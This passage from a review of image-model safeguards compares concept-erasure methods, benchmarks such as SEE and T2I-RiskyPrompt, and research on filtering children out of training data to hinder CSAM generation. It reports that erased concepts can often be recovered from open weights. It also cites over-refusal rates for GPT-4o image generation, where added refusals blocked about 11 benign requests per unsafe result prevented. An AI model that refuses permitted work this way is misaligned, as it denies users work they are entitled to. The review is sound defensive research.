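Several later methods extend these two. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept, then merges the add-ons into the model with a formula like UCE's, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE doesn't work on autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), repeatedly calculates which text vectors would still produce the target and erases them too. SPM stores each erasure in a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model.

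AdvUnlearn trains ESD against altered versions of the target concept's description. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn also penalises changes to a set of retained concepts and worked best when it edited the text encoder. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders with fine-tuning of the cross-attention layers.

### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

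Early tests mostly checked whether a model still drew the target when prompted with its name, and whether it could still draw a few other objects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much more detailed test, the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE). It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broad classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, because its size, colour and material can each take one of three values or go unmentioned (4 × 4 × 4). The researchers generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 per model.

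They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the target is "car", then "small red car" belongs to the target set too, and everything else belongs to the preserve set. CLIP and three question-answering models checked what each picture contained. CLIP's results were as follows:

| Model | Target still appears | Kept concept appears | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
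| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Across all four models, accuracy fell from about 92% to 23–35% on target concepts and to 53–68% on kept concepts. A method can therefore fail to erase the target fully and still damage the concepts it was meant to keep.

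Erasure worked best on the target concept and its closest variants, and was less complete for more distant variants. Among the concepts that were supposed to survive, those most similar to the target were damaged most. For example, after the researchers erased "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair, whichever method they had used.

Erasing a broad class often left the model able to draw its members. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle 92–95% of the time, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven classes, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. Erasure worked better for kitchen items and indoor objects, where the rate fell to 57–66%. Developers can't assume that erasing a category's name removes everything in the category, and may have to list its members in the target set.

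The last column of the table comes from prompts that give the target an attribute and add a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. Even the unedited model often gives the attribute to the wrong object, much as "rusty" spread to the shed in the shovel example. Erasure raised the rate of this error by 17 to 26 percentage points. When the bench disappeared, the model's attention for "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model produced a wooden bird.

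The researchers also tried erasing an object along with its 63 variants, either all at once or one after another. Erasing them one after another removed the target much more effectively. In one example, the models edited by every method still drew something like a teddy bear after everything was erased at once, but none did after the variants were erased in sequence. This comparison covers only how well the target is removed, but in the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD tended to damage the model more when they erased artists one after another.

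SEE contains only objects and easily visible attributes, so its percentages may not carry over to violence or nudity. Its most useful lesson for those concepts is probably that an erasure may be far from complete even if it passes a test that uses the target's plain name.

### What the model should draw instead

ESD pushes the model away from the target concept, while UCE substitutes something else for it. Both usually redirect the model toward something generic, such as an empty prompt, whatever the target is. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this causes avoidable damage.

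They first measured where the damage occurs. They chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), and generated 500 images of each before and after every erasure. If G₀(c) is the share of images in which a classifier recognises concept c in the original model, and G_e(c) is the share after erasing concept e, then the damage is

$$\Delta(e, c) = G_0(c) - G_e(c)$$

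These values form a graph in which each point is a concept and the strength of a link is the damage that erasing one concept does to another. Most of the strong links connect concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer made the model worse at generating other dog breeds but hardly affected trucks or saxophones. The links also have a direction, since erasing one concept can damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first.

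The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells). The model got worse at drawing them whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. Concepts that a model already draws unreliably seem to be fragile, and a test on common objects would miss them.

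If erasing a concept damaged only closely related ones, the average over all other objects should fall much less than the 25 to 39 percentage points that kept concepts lost in SEE. SEE's longer prompts may partly explain the difference, because they ask for combinations such as a small red wooden car, which may be easier to disrupt than a single object. Neither team tested the other's prompts, so this remains a guess.

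Bui and colleagues then erased the same concepts with different replacements. A synonym caused the least damage but hardly erased the concept. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept that looks different enough, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. This makes sense because the model has to change less to draw a different dog than to draw nothing in particular.

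Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), finds such a replacement automatically. For each target c_e it solves

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_t} \;\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2$$

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the edited one and c_t is the replacement. The inner search looks for the c_t that makes the total as large as possible. The first term is large when the replacement differs from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit is disturbing the replacement, which points to a close relative. Training then reduces both terms, so the model learns to draw the replacement when asked for the target while still drawing the replacement properly. The replacement can be a mixture of a few words. For nudity, the search found words such as "model", "drawing" and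 "toy".

In the main test, the researchers erased five object classes at once and tried to keep five others. The table shows how often a classifier's top five guesses missed an erased class or included a kept one:

| Method | Erased class absent | Kept class present |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AP, an earlier method by the same group | 96.1% | 79.9% |
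| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE erased slightly less but preserved nearly everything else. The gain was smaller for nudity. At the detector's middle setting, 1.5% of AGE's pictures showed exposed body parts, compared with 1.7% for AP and 2.4% for ESD. At the most sensitive setting, AP did better, with 3.6% to AGE's 5.1%, though AGE changed ordinary pictures less than any other method. For artists' styles, AP erased more than AGE but preserved less.

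In SEE, UCE was the best method at preserving the concepts meant to be kept, but it was the worst in this test, so the ranking depends heavily on the test used. One likely reason is that this test removed five classes at once.

If a developer replaces an erased concept with a similar one, users may not notice the substitution. Someone who asks for an erased dog breed, for example, will get a convincing picture of another breed. If the erased concept is harmful, the developer also has to check that the replacement is acceptable, since similar concepts may be harmful too.

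### When the harm is in the combination

Erasing single concepts doesn't help when harmless concepts become harmful in combination. For example, a service may want to allow pictures of children and pictures of whisky bottles, but not pictures of children drinking. Erasing either concept would stop the model from making many ordinary pictures properly.

*Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents CoGFD, a method for erasing a combination of concepts while keeping each concept usable on its own. Because many combinations can express the same theme, CoGFD uses a language model to generate a graph of combinations that share a theme. It then trains the image model to separate the features that occur together. Nie and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, which tended to damage the individual concepts.

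*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) introduces TRUST, which needs about half as many training steps as CoGFD. Erasing four concept combinations lowered a question-based score of how well the model follows other prompts by only 0.02 and raised the FID by less than one point.

Four is a small number, though. A thousand concepts form more than 166 million groups of three, and nobody can list all the harmful ones. A language model can suggest many that people would overlook, but it has to start from a theme that someone has thought of. Whether a combination is harmful also depends on context, since a child standing near a bottle at a family dinner is different from a child drinking from it. Erasing combinations seems best suited to a few specific scenes that are unacceptable in nearly every context.

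Ordinary erasure can also weaken a model's ability to combine benign concepts. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that aggressive erasure often makes models worse at composing scenes from neutral prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports that after RECE erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's score on GenEval, a test whose prompts are unrelated to nudity, fell from 42% to 38%. Its success at drawing two requested objects fell from 40% to 27%.

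### Rewarding safe pictures

Kumar and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of a fixed replacement. The model generates a group of pictures for each prompt, and a scoring model rates how well each one matches the prompt. Training makes pictures that score above the group's average more likely. With an unsafe prompt, this would reward unsafe pictures, so the method first moves the prompt's vector z towards safety:

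$$z' = \frac{z + \alpha v}{\lVert z + \alpha v \rVert}$$

Here v is the direction from a set of unsafe descriptions to a set of safe ones, and α, normally 0.5, sets how far to move along it. A picture for an unsafe prompt then scores best if it matches a safer version of the request. Benign prompts keep their original vectors.

The researchers compared their main version with a stricter one that penalises unsafe content without any safe descriptions to aim for. On I2P they found:

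| | Original model | Main version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts detected | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Of these, breasts, buttocks or genitals | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Inappropriate images, all seven categories | 48.9% | 18.1% | 33.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the 15 detections and the 18.1% together, but they come from different versions. The stricter version's advantage nearly disappears without the feet, bellies and armpits that make up most of the remaining detections. That version also lost about half of the improvement on other kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. Both versions were trained mainly on prompts about nudity, so the main version's broader improvement suggests that a model generalises better when it learns what to draw as well as what to avoid.

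Another experiment supports the same conclusion. A reward that only penalized resemblance to unsafe prompts lowered the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018 but increased the FID from 91 to 167. The method's normal reward lowered the unsafe score further, to 0.002, with an FID of 99.

Kumar and colleagues also report that their training improved composition, with GenEval rising from 42% to 48%. But they trained that version on more than 7,000 prompts similar to GenEval's. When they trained the model only on prompts about nudity, the score rose to 44%, which is a fairer measure of the effect of safety training alone. On ordinary captions, the FID worsened from 37 to 52, whereas UCE left it almost unchanged. The researchers blame the synthetic pictures used in training and consider FID a poor guide to quality. Still, judging by the change in FID, ordinary pictures changed considerably, even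 if people might not find them worse.

### Keeping harmless look-alikes

A concept has many names and appearances, and an erasure that covers only one of them is incomplete. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to erase nudity with ESD, using increasingly long lists of words. Erasure soon stopped improving much, while the quality of ordinary pictures declined. Their method, Co-Erasing, combines words with pictures of the target that the model itself generated, and is designed to focus on the parts of each picture that match the target's name.

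Pictures bring in other features, however, such as shape and pose. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, checked what happens to harmless things that resemble the target. They erased guns or tench (a freshwater fish) and measured how often the model could still draw certain similar things:

| Method | Camera, after erasing guns | Phone, after erasing guns | Goldfish, after erasing tench |
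|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| ESD | 68.3% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 93.9% | 59.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 53.1% | 48.2% |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 95.9% | 96.3% |

In the simplest test, Co-Erasing removed guns completely, but the model then successfully drew cameras less than half as often as before. The usual checks on everyday captions would hardly reveal this loss, since few of those captions mention anything that resembles a gun.

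TICoE, the researchers' own method, also uses both words and pictures. A language model writes varied descriptions of the target, and each training step uses a random weighted average of their text vectors. Each average lies between the vectors it combines, so training covers many wordings without straying into unrelated concepts. The method also examines generated pictures of the target at several scales to distinguish the target from things that only share its outline. It then trains the model towards the same kind of goal as ESD. TICoE removed guns as completely as Co-Erasing did and left the look-alikes nearly untouched.

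The percentages seem to come from only about 60 pictures of cameras per method, so TICoE's lead over UCE on cameras is roughly three pictures. Its lead over Co-Erasing is far too large to be due to chance.

The supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* provides the clearest sign that strict erasure can conflict with benign use. It gives every method the same broad set of descriptions. With these descriptions, UCE's failure rate on guns fell from 8% to 2%, but its score for preserving look-alikes, apparently for the camera, fell from 87% to 40%. ESD's preservation score also fell, from 68% to 60%, with no improvement in erasure on the same measure. TICoE's preservation score was 92%, so covering more wordings doesn't have to reduce preservation this much. TICoE took 52 minutes and UCE took two, but the extra time matters little to a developer who erases a concept once and distributes the result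 to many people.

### Removed, or only out of reach?

A model that no longer draws a concept on request may still contain everything it needs to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that redirect the model when a prompt names the target from methods that make the model less likely to produce the target under any circumstances. The second kind should better resist attempts to recover the concept, but may damage more of the nearby concepts.

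UCE is a fairly clear case of redirection. It changes only the matrices that process the prompt, so the rest of the network keeps what it learned about the target's appearance. ESD-u changes the rest of the network, so it is more likely to remove that knowledge, which is consistent with its stronger effect on nudity and its greater damage to other objects. SEE's result for broad classes also looks like redirection, because a model that had lost its knowledge of vehicles would be unlikely to still draw 92–95% of them.

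In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD's erasure as permanent, even for users with access to the weights. But later work, including SEE and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), has found that erased concepts can often be brought back.

How much this matters depends on who controls the model. Redirection may be enough for a closed-weight model, especially for content the model adds unasked. In an open-weight model, erasure will still protect ordinary users from unwanted images, but the maker shouldn't count on it to stop someone determined to recover the concept.

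## Removing a concept from the training data

Erasing a concept from a trained model can leave enough knowledge behind for people to recover the concept. Concept filtering is meant to avoid this by removing images of the concept before training, so that the model never learns it. Much of the recent work on this approach concerns CSAM.

### Why removing CSAM isn't enough

Developers can find some of the CSAM in a dataset by matching images against records of known material. Removing it is an obvious first step, but models can combine concepts, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any.

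For this reason, child-safety groups advise developers to keep the two kinds of images apart. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) gives the fullest version of this advice. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, wrote it with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. It asks developers of open-source models to do their best to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. For models that make people look younger, it advises against any training on adult sexual content.

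Thorn rates the impact of this measure as "significant", the higher of its two ratings, which it defines as a game-changing intervention. It expects separation to make CSAM harder to produce, both with the released model and with versions that people have trained further. It also expects fewer cases of models accidentally producing CSAM from an innocuous prompt. Developers can follow the advice by removing the images of children, the adult content, or both.

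### The case for filtering

One argument for filtering is that a developer can always teach a model new things with more data, but making it forget something is much harder. OpenAI made this argument in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). It had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an early image model, and for this reason had set the filters to remove too much rather than too little.

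Another argument for filtering is that it acts before an abusive image is made, when later measures would come too late. Safer by Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) points out that nobody can "un-create" such an image, which may spread beyond the reach of takedown requests. Shultz (2026) argues in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that rules for removing sexual deepfakes of adults similarly apply only once someone has found the image, and that people often make these images with tools they have downloaded to their own computers.

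In April 2024, companies began making public commitments based on these ideas. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The version of the commitments in Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* commits companies to "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in training data, which they could do without separating the two. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further and promises to separate them. Civitai told Thorn that it had no training data to clean, because it only hosts other people's models.

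Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that, after the first year, leading companies had filtered multiple datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. It also warned that removing CSAM wasn't enough, and that more companies needed a strategy for the risk that models combine separate concepts to produce it. The companies supplied this information, and Thorn didn't verify it.

### Choosing what to remove

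The commitments came before anyone had tested whether removing children from training data would achieve its purpose. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the first such test in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

The researchers first had to decide which concept to filter. Removing all images of people would probably work, since an earlier team they cite trained a model without such images and then couldn't get it to draw people. But a model that can't draw people is useless for most purposes. CSAM combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, so removing either from the data should be enough in principle. The researchers chose to remove images of children because age is easier to define than sexual explicitness. Their definition covers any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings and pictures that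 show only part of the body, since a model could learn what children look like from these too.

If D is the original dataset, the filtered one is

$$D' = \{(x,t) \in D : F(x,t) = 0\}$$

where x is an image, t is its caption, and F is a detector that gives 1 if it finds a child and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on whatever F misses, so the protection can't be any more complete than the detector.

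### How many children the detectors missed

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors. Some searched the captions for words such as "toddler", some ran the captions through a language model, some estimated the ages of faces, and some used a vision-language model to check whether the picture contained a child. They also combined approaches, flagging an image if either of two detectors did.

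The images came from CC3M, a collection of web pictures with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M in which software had found a human face. People had labelled about 10,000 images from CC3M, all showing people, and 2,000 from LAION-Face. The detectors that found the most children gave these results:

| Dataset | Information used | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
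|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best detector for CC3M combined a vision-language model with a list of 556 words and other markers. The detector counted a listed word even inside a longer one, so it flagged captions with "celebration", which contains "brat". This matching caused many of the false positives and caught few additional children. Compared with matching whole words, it raised the true positive rate on LAION-Face from 86.1% to 87.3% and the false positive rate from 7.8% to 18.1%.

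The best detector for LAION-Face was too slow to use. At 7.5 seconds per image, it would have needed more than eight years to check all 34 million images one at a time. The researchers instead used the CC3M detector for both datasets, which lowered the true positive rate on LAION-Face to 87.3%.

They then estimated how many child images remained. In CC3M, 41.9% of the 2,267,817 images contain people, 16.9% of those contain a child, and the detector missed 6.1% of the children:

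$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 9{,}800$$

In LAION-Face, 11.9% of the images contain a child and the detector missed 12.7% of them:

$$34{,}325{,}695 \times 0.119 \times 0.127 \approx 519{,}000$$

Child images therefore made up about 0.6% of the filtered CC3M and 2% of the filtered LAION-Face. The LAION-Face estimate is less certain because the true positive rate comes from only 237 labelled child images. That rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which alone means that the number of remaining images could be anywhere from roughly 350,000 to 690,000.

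Filtering a larger dataset would leave more images of children in it. If children appeared in 7% of two billion images, the same share as in CC3M, even the detector that catches 93.9% of such images would miss more than eight million. Checking every image by hand would presumably find most of these, but very few developers could afford it.

### A harmless stand-in

To test whether the remaining images mattered, the researchers trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. They used Stable Diffusion's original design and gave both models in each pair the same settings, starting weights and order of images. Any consistent difference within a pair should therefore come from the filtering.

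Testing these models on CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses. They had filtered children out of the training data, and glasses stood in for the concept they had left in. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. More than 1,100 people rated the pictures, with at least three rating each one. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

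The main measure is how many attempts someone needs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the measure is the smallest n for which

$$1 - (1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

At a hypothetical success rate r of 0.2 per attempt, a person needs 14 attempts (n) to have at least a 95% chance of one success. If r were 0.001, n would be about 3,000. Halving the success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, so a filter has to make success extremely rare to slow a determined person down much.

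After filtering, 12 attempts were enough on the CC3M model and 9 on the LAION-Face model, which implies that roughly 23% and 30% of single attempts succeeded. The model trained on more data was easier to misuse, but its training data also had more leftover images of children and it was better at drawing faces, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Filtering still lowered raters' confidence that a picture showed a child with glasses by more than two points on a seven-point scale. It also raised the children's average apparent age from 7 or 8 to about 15. A picture of a 15-year-old rightly counts as a success, because the legal definition of CSAM in the United States covers everyone under 18. But 17-year-olds are hard to tell from young adults, so other viewers would probably have taken some of the successes to show adults.

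### What the experiment can establish

The number 12 isn't an estimate of how many attempts CSAM would take. Glasses are a small, common addition to a face, and both datasets contain many adults wearing them. Sexual content is more varied and changes much more of a picture, so combining it with a filtered concept could be considerably harder. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this. Their pictures mostly showed faces, so the results also provide little evidence about pictures without faces.

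Dataset size probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Commercial models train on hundreds or thousands of times as many images as CC3M contains. With the same detector, more images of children would remain and the model would be better at combining concepts, so the researchers expect large models to need fewer attempts. It is unknown how far these two biases cancel out.

The filter also covered only the image generator's training data. Like most developers, the researchers used a ready-made text encoder, CLIP's, which had been trained on other data. Training a text encoder on filtered data as well might give more protection, but it would be expensive.

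Even with these limits, the experiment is strong evidence that removing about 90% of a concept's images does not remove the concept. It is less informative about another way to follow Thorn's advice, which is to remove the adult content and keep the images of children. Creţu and colleagues mention that Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images with the highest automatic scores for explicitness, and that later studies still got explicit pictures from it. This suggests a similar problem with leftover images, but nobody has run the same controlled comparison for adult content.

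### The difference between closed and open weights

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none.

For a closed-weight model, "limited" may still be useful, because filtering multiplies the effect of the other safeguards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that filtering lowers the success rate from 60% to 20%. By itself, this raises the number of attempts from 4 to 14. If the service's other checks also block 90% of the harmful pictures, the success rates fall to 6% and 2%, and filtering raises the number of attempts from 49 to 149. Filtering then adds 100 attempts instead of 10, and each one gives the service another chance to notice the would-be abuser. Creţu and colleagues didn't test filtering together with other defences, and they warn that people who seek out CSAM are highly motivated and may tolerate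 long delays.

Anyone can alter the weights of an open-weight model. When the researchers did so, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the CC3M model needed one more.

Better detectors wouldn't solve this. To simulate perfect filtering, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's training ended. No prompt they tried made the model draw the character. After they altered the weights, it drew the character wearing glasses in more than 85 of 100 pictures. The test covered only one character and one model, but the result isn't surprising, since hobbyists routinely teach open-weight models new characters the same way.

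This is a problem for Thorn's advice, which tells developers of open-source models specifically to separate children and adult content. Thorn expects this to make a model harder to misuse after people train it further, but for the stand-in that benefit was close to zero. Thorn also expects fewer accidental images from innocuous prompts. Creţu and colleagues didn't measure that, because all their tests involved someone trying to produce the picture. Filtering may therefore still protect ordinary users of an open-weight model.

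### Misuse of open-weight models in 2026

In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published an investigation of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. Seven of the nine most-used image-editing tools there produced a fake nude in response to a simple request, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), which also reports that France's commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and French authorities. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

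These tools alter existing photographs, whereas Creţu and colleagues studied models that generate images from text. It is also unclear from the reports whether the developers had filtered their training data. The investigation is therefore better evidence that harmful tools are easy to find than that filtering has failed.

The harm falls mostly on women. Shultz checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found that 138 women and nine men appeared in sexual deepfakes or had been linked to them by websites. That is about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Countries with laws specifically against deepfakes didn't have lower rates.

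AI-generated CSAM is also becoming more common. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore nearly tripled, though some of the increase could come from better searching. The totals don't distinguish between images made with open-weight and closed-weight models.

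If safeguards inside an open-weight model can't stop determined people, the sites that distribute models become more important. Thorn calls hosting sites and search engines "untapped chokepoints" because many don't consistently check models before publishing them or remove abusive tools from search results. These measures could make harmful versions harder for newcomers to find, though they can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

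### What benign users lose

Filtering out images of children is meant to stop a model from drawing children, and this is also its largest harm to benign uses. A model that can't draw children is little use to someone illustrating a picture book, a school prospectus or a leaflet about vaccinations. False positives add to the loss. The detector removed about 27% of the images in each dataset, and the rates above imply that roughly three quarters of those removed from CC3M, and three fifths of those removed from LAION-Face, showed no child.

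Filtering can also affect concepts that merely tend to appear with children. A standard measure of image quality hardly registered this, with a significant change in only two of eight comparisons. Creţu and colleagues therefore also tested three related concepts, generating 50 pictures each for "woman", "mother" and "playground" with every model. They repeated the test with models trained on data from a more precise filter, which wrongly flagged fewer images and missed slightly more children. The table shows the changes relative to the unfiltered models, with asterisks for those that chance would rarely produce:

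| Change | CC3M, original filter | CC3M, precise filter | LAION-Face, original filter | LAION-Face, precise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the picture shows a playground (points) | −0.4 | −0.9* | −2.3* | −1.8* |
| Apparent age of "mother" (years) | +12.5* | +13.6* | +8.8* | +2.9 |
| Odds that "mother" isn't photographic | ×2.4 | ×3.6* | ×3.7* | ×3.4* |
| Odds that "woman" isn't photographic | ×0.9 | ×0.9 | ×2.2* | ×0.6 |

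Pictures of playgrounds worsened most in models trained on LAION-Face, where every image contains a face. Most of the faces at playgrounds probably belong to children, so the filter would have removed nearly all the playground examples. More than half the images in CC3M contain no people, so some pictures of empty playgrounds remained for training. Mothers probably looked older because photographs of young mothers often include their children, and the filter removed those too. Filtering didn't make mothers harder to draw, and on CC3M it made them easier, perhaps because the remaining pictures were simpler.

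The precise filter fixed two of the problems on LAION-Face. Mothers no longer looked significantly older, and pictures of women were no longer less photographic. But on CC3M it made playgrounds harder for the model to draw and pictures of mothers less photographic, both significant changes that the original filter hadn't caused. Creţu and colleagues conclude that both filters have unintended consequences.

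That conclusion is sound, but the evidence that the precise filter caused new problems is weaker. The original filter had already shifted both of those CC3M results in the same direction, though not by a statistically significant amount. For mothers, the difference between the two filters is well within the margin of error. The researchers also trained only one model with each filter, so some of the variation may come from differences between training runs.

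A larger dataset would probably still contain enough playgrounds after filtering for a model to learn to draw them. It might not correct the age of the mothers, because that depends on which mothers the filter removes, not how many remain.

### How filtering changed the pictures of women

OpenAI found a similar side effect in 2022. It tested the filters for DALL·E 2 by training two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less violent and sexual content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

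OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two reasons for the difference: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women.

The change in the captions seems too small to explain the change in the pictures. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined uses after filtering. The filters may have removed an unusually large share of certain kinds of pictures of women, or classifier-free guidance might have exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI didn't report a test that would distinguish between these explanations.

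Its remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight. In OpenAI's illustration, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

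If the classifier assigns an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, that image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% each, and the model's images became much more like those of the model trained on unfiltered data.

Creţu and colleagues didn't try reweighting. It might make the mothers look younger again, because the data would still contain some pictures of young mothers without their children. It would help less with playgrounds on LAION-Face, since too few examples may be left to reweight.

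Filtering for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of the data, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images didn't break its rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that for the next model the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and used narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against pictures of women. OpenAI could let more through because DALL·E 3 was a closed-weight model, and separate checks on prompts and finished images could catch some of what the looser filters allowed. Developers who release their weights can't rely on such checks.

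## Testing a safeguard on harmful and benign use together

Creţu and colleagues generated pictures of mothers and found that filtering had made the mothers look older. They would have missed this if they had relied on the standard quality score, which had hardly changed. To decide whether to release a safeguard, a developer needs an acceptance test, which is a fixed set of checks that the safeguard has to pass. The test should count both the harmful images that get through and the benign requests that go wrong.

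In 2025, OpenAI reported rates of both unsafe results and over-refusals for GPT-4o's image generation. In one comparison, letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards, reduced unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised over-refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. If both figures cover the same prompts, that is roughly 11 extra over-refusals for each unsafe result prevented. Measuring only unsafe results would have made the change look like a small improvement.

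### What two recent benchmarks count

In *T2ISafety* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues test image models for toxicity, privacy and fairness. They collected about 70,000 prompts in 44 categories, and had people label 68,000 images to train and test an automatic judge. For toxicity and privacy, a model's score is the share of its images that the judge rates safe. For fairness, they measure how concentrated the images are in particular genders, ages and races, using the formula that Kolli and colleagues used for occupations. An even mix scores 0.

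*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out fairness and describes the harms in more detail. Its 6,432 prompts fall into 14 categories, including copyrighted characters and political figures. For each prompt, people noted which visible element made its pictures risky, and a small vision-language model then looks for that element, with 91.8% accuracy. The model under test draws two images per prompt and fails if either is risky, so its failure rate is higher than its share of risky images. A model with a 50% chance of drawing a risky image each time would fail on 75% of prompts.

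The researchers applied nine defences to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three are new to this report. SPEED edits weights directly, as UCE does, while SafetyDPO and TRCE fine-tune the model. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced a risky image and two measures of damage to ordinary pictures. A lower CLIP score means pictures match their prompts less well.

| Defence | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal | CLIP score | FID |
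|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 31.0 | – |
| Negative prompt | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 14.9 |
| SAFREE | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 29.7 | 16.6 |
| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 28.4 | 23.1 |
| SPEED | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 29.8 | 21.8 |
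| SafetyDPO | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 15.8 |
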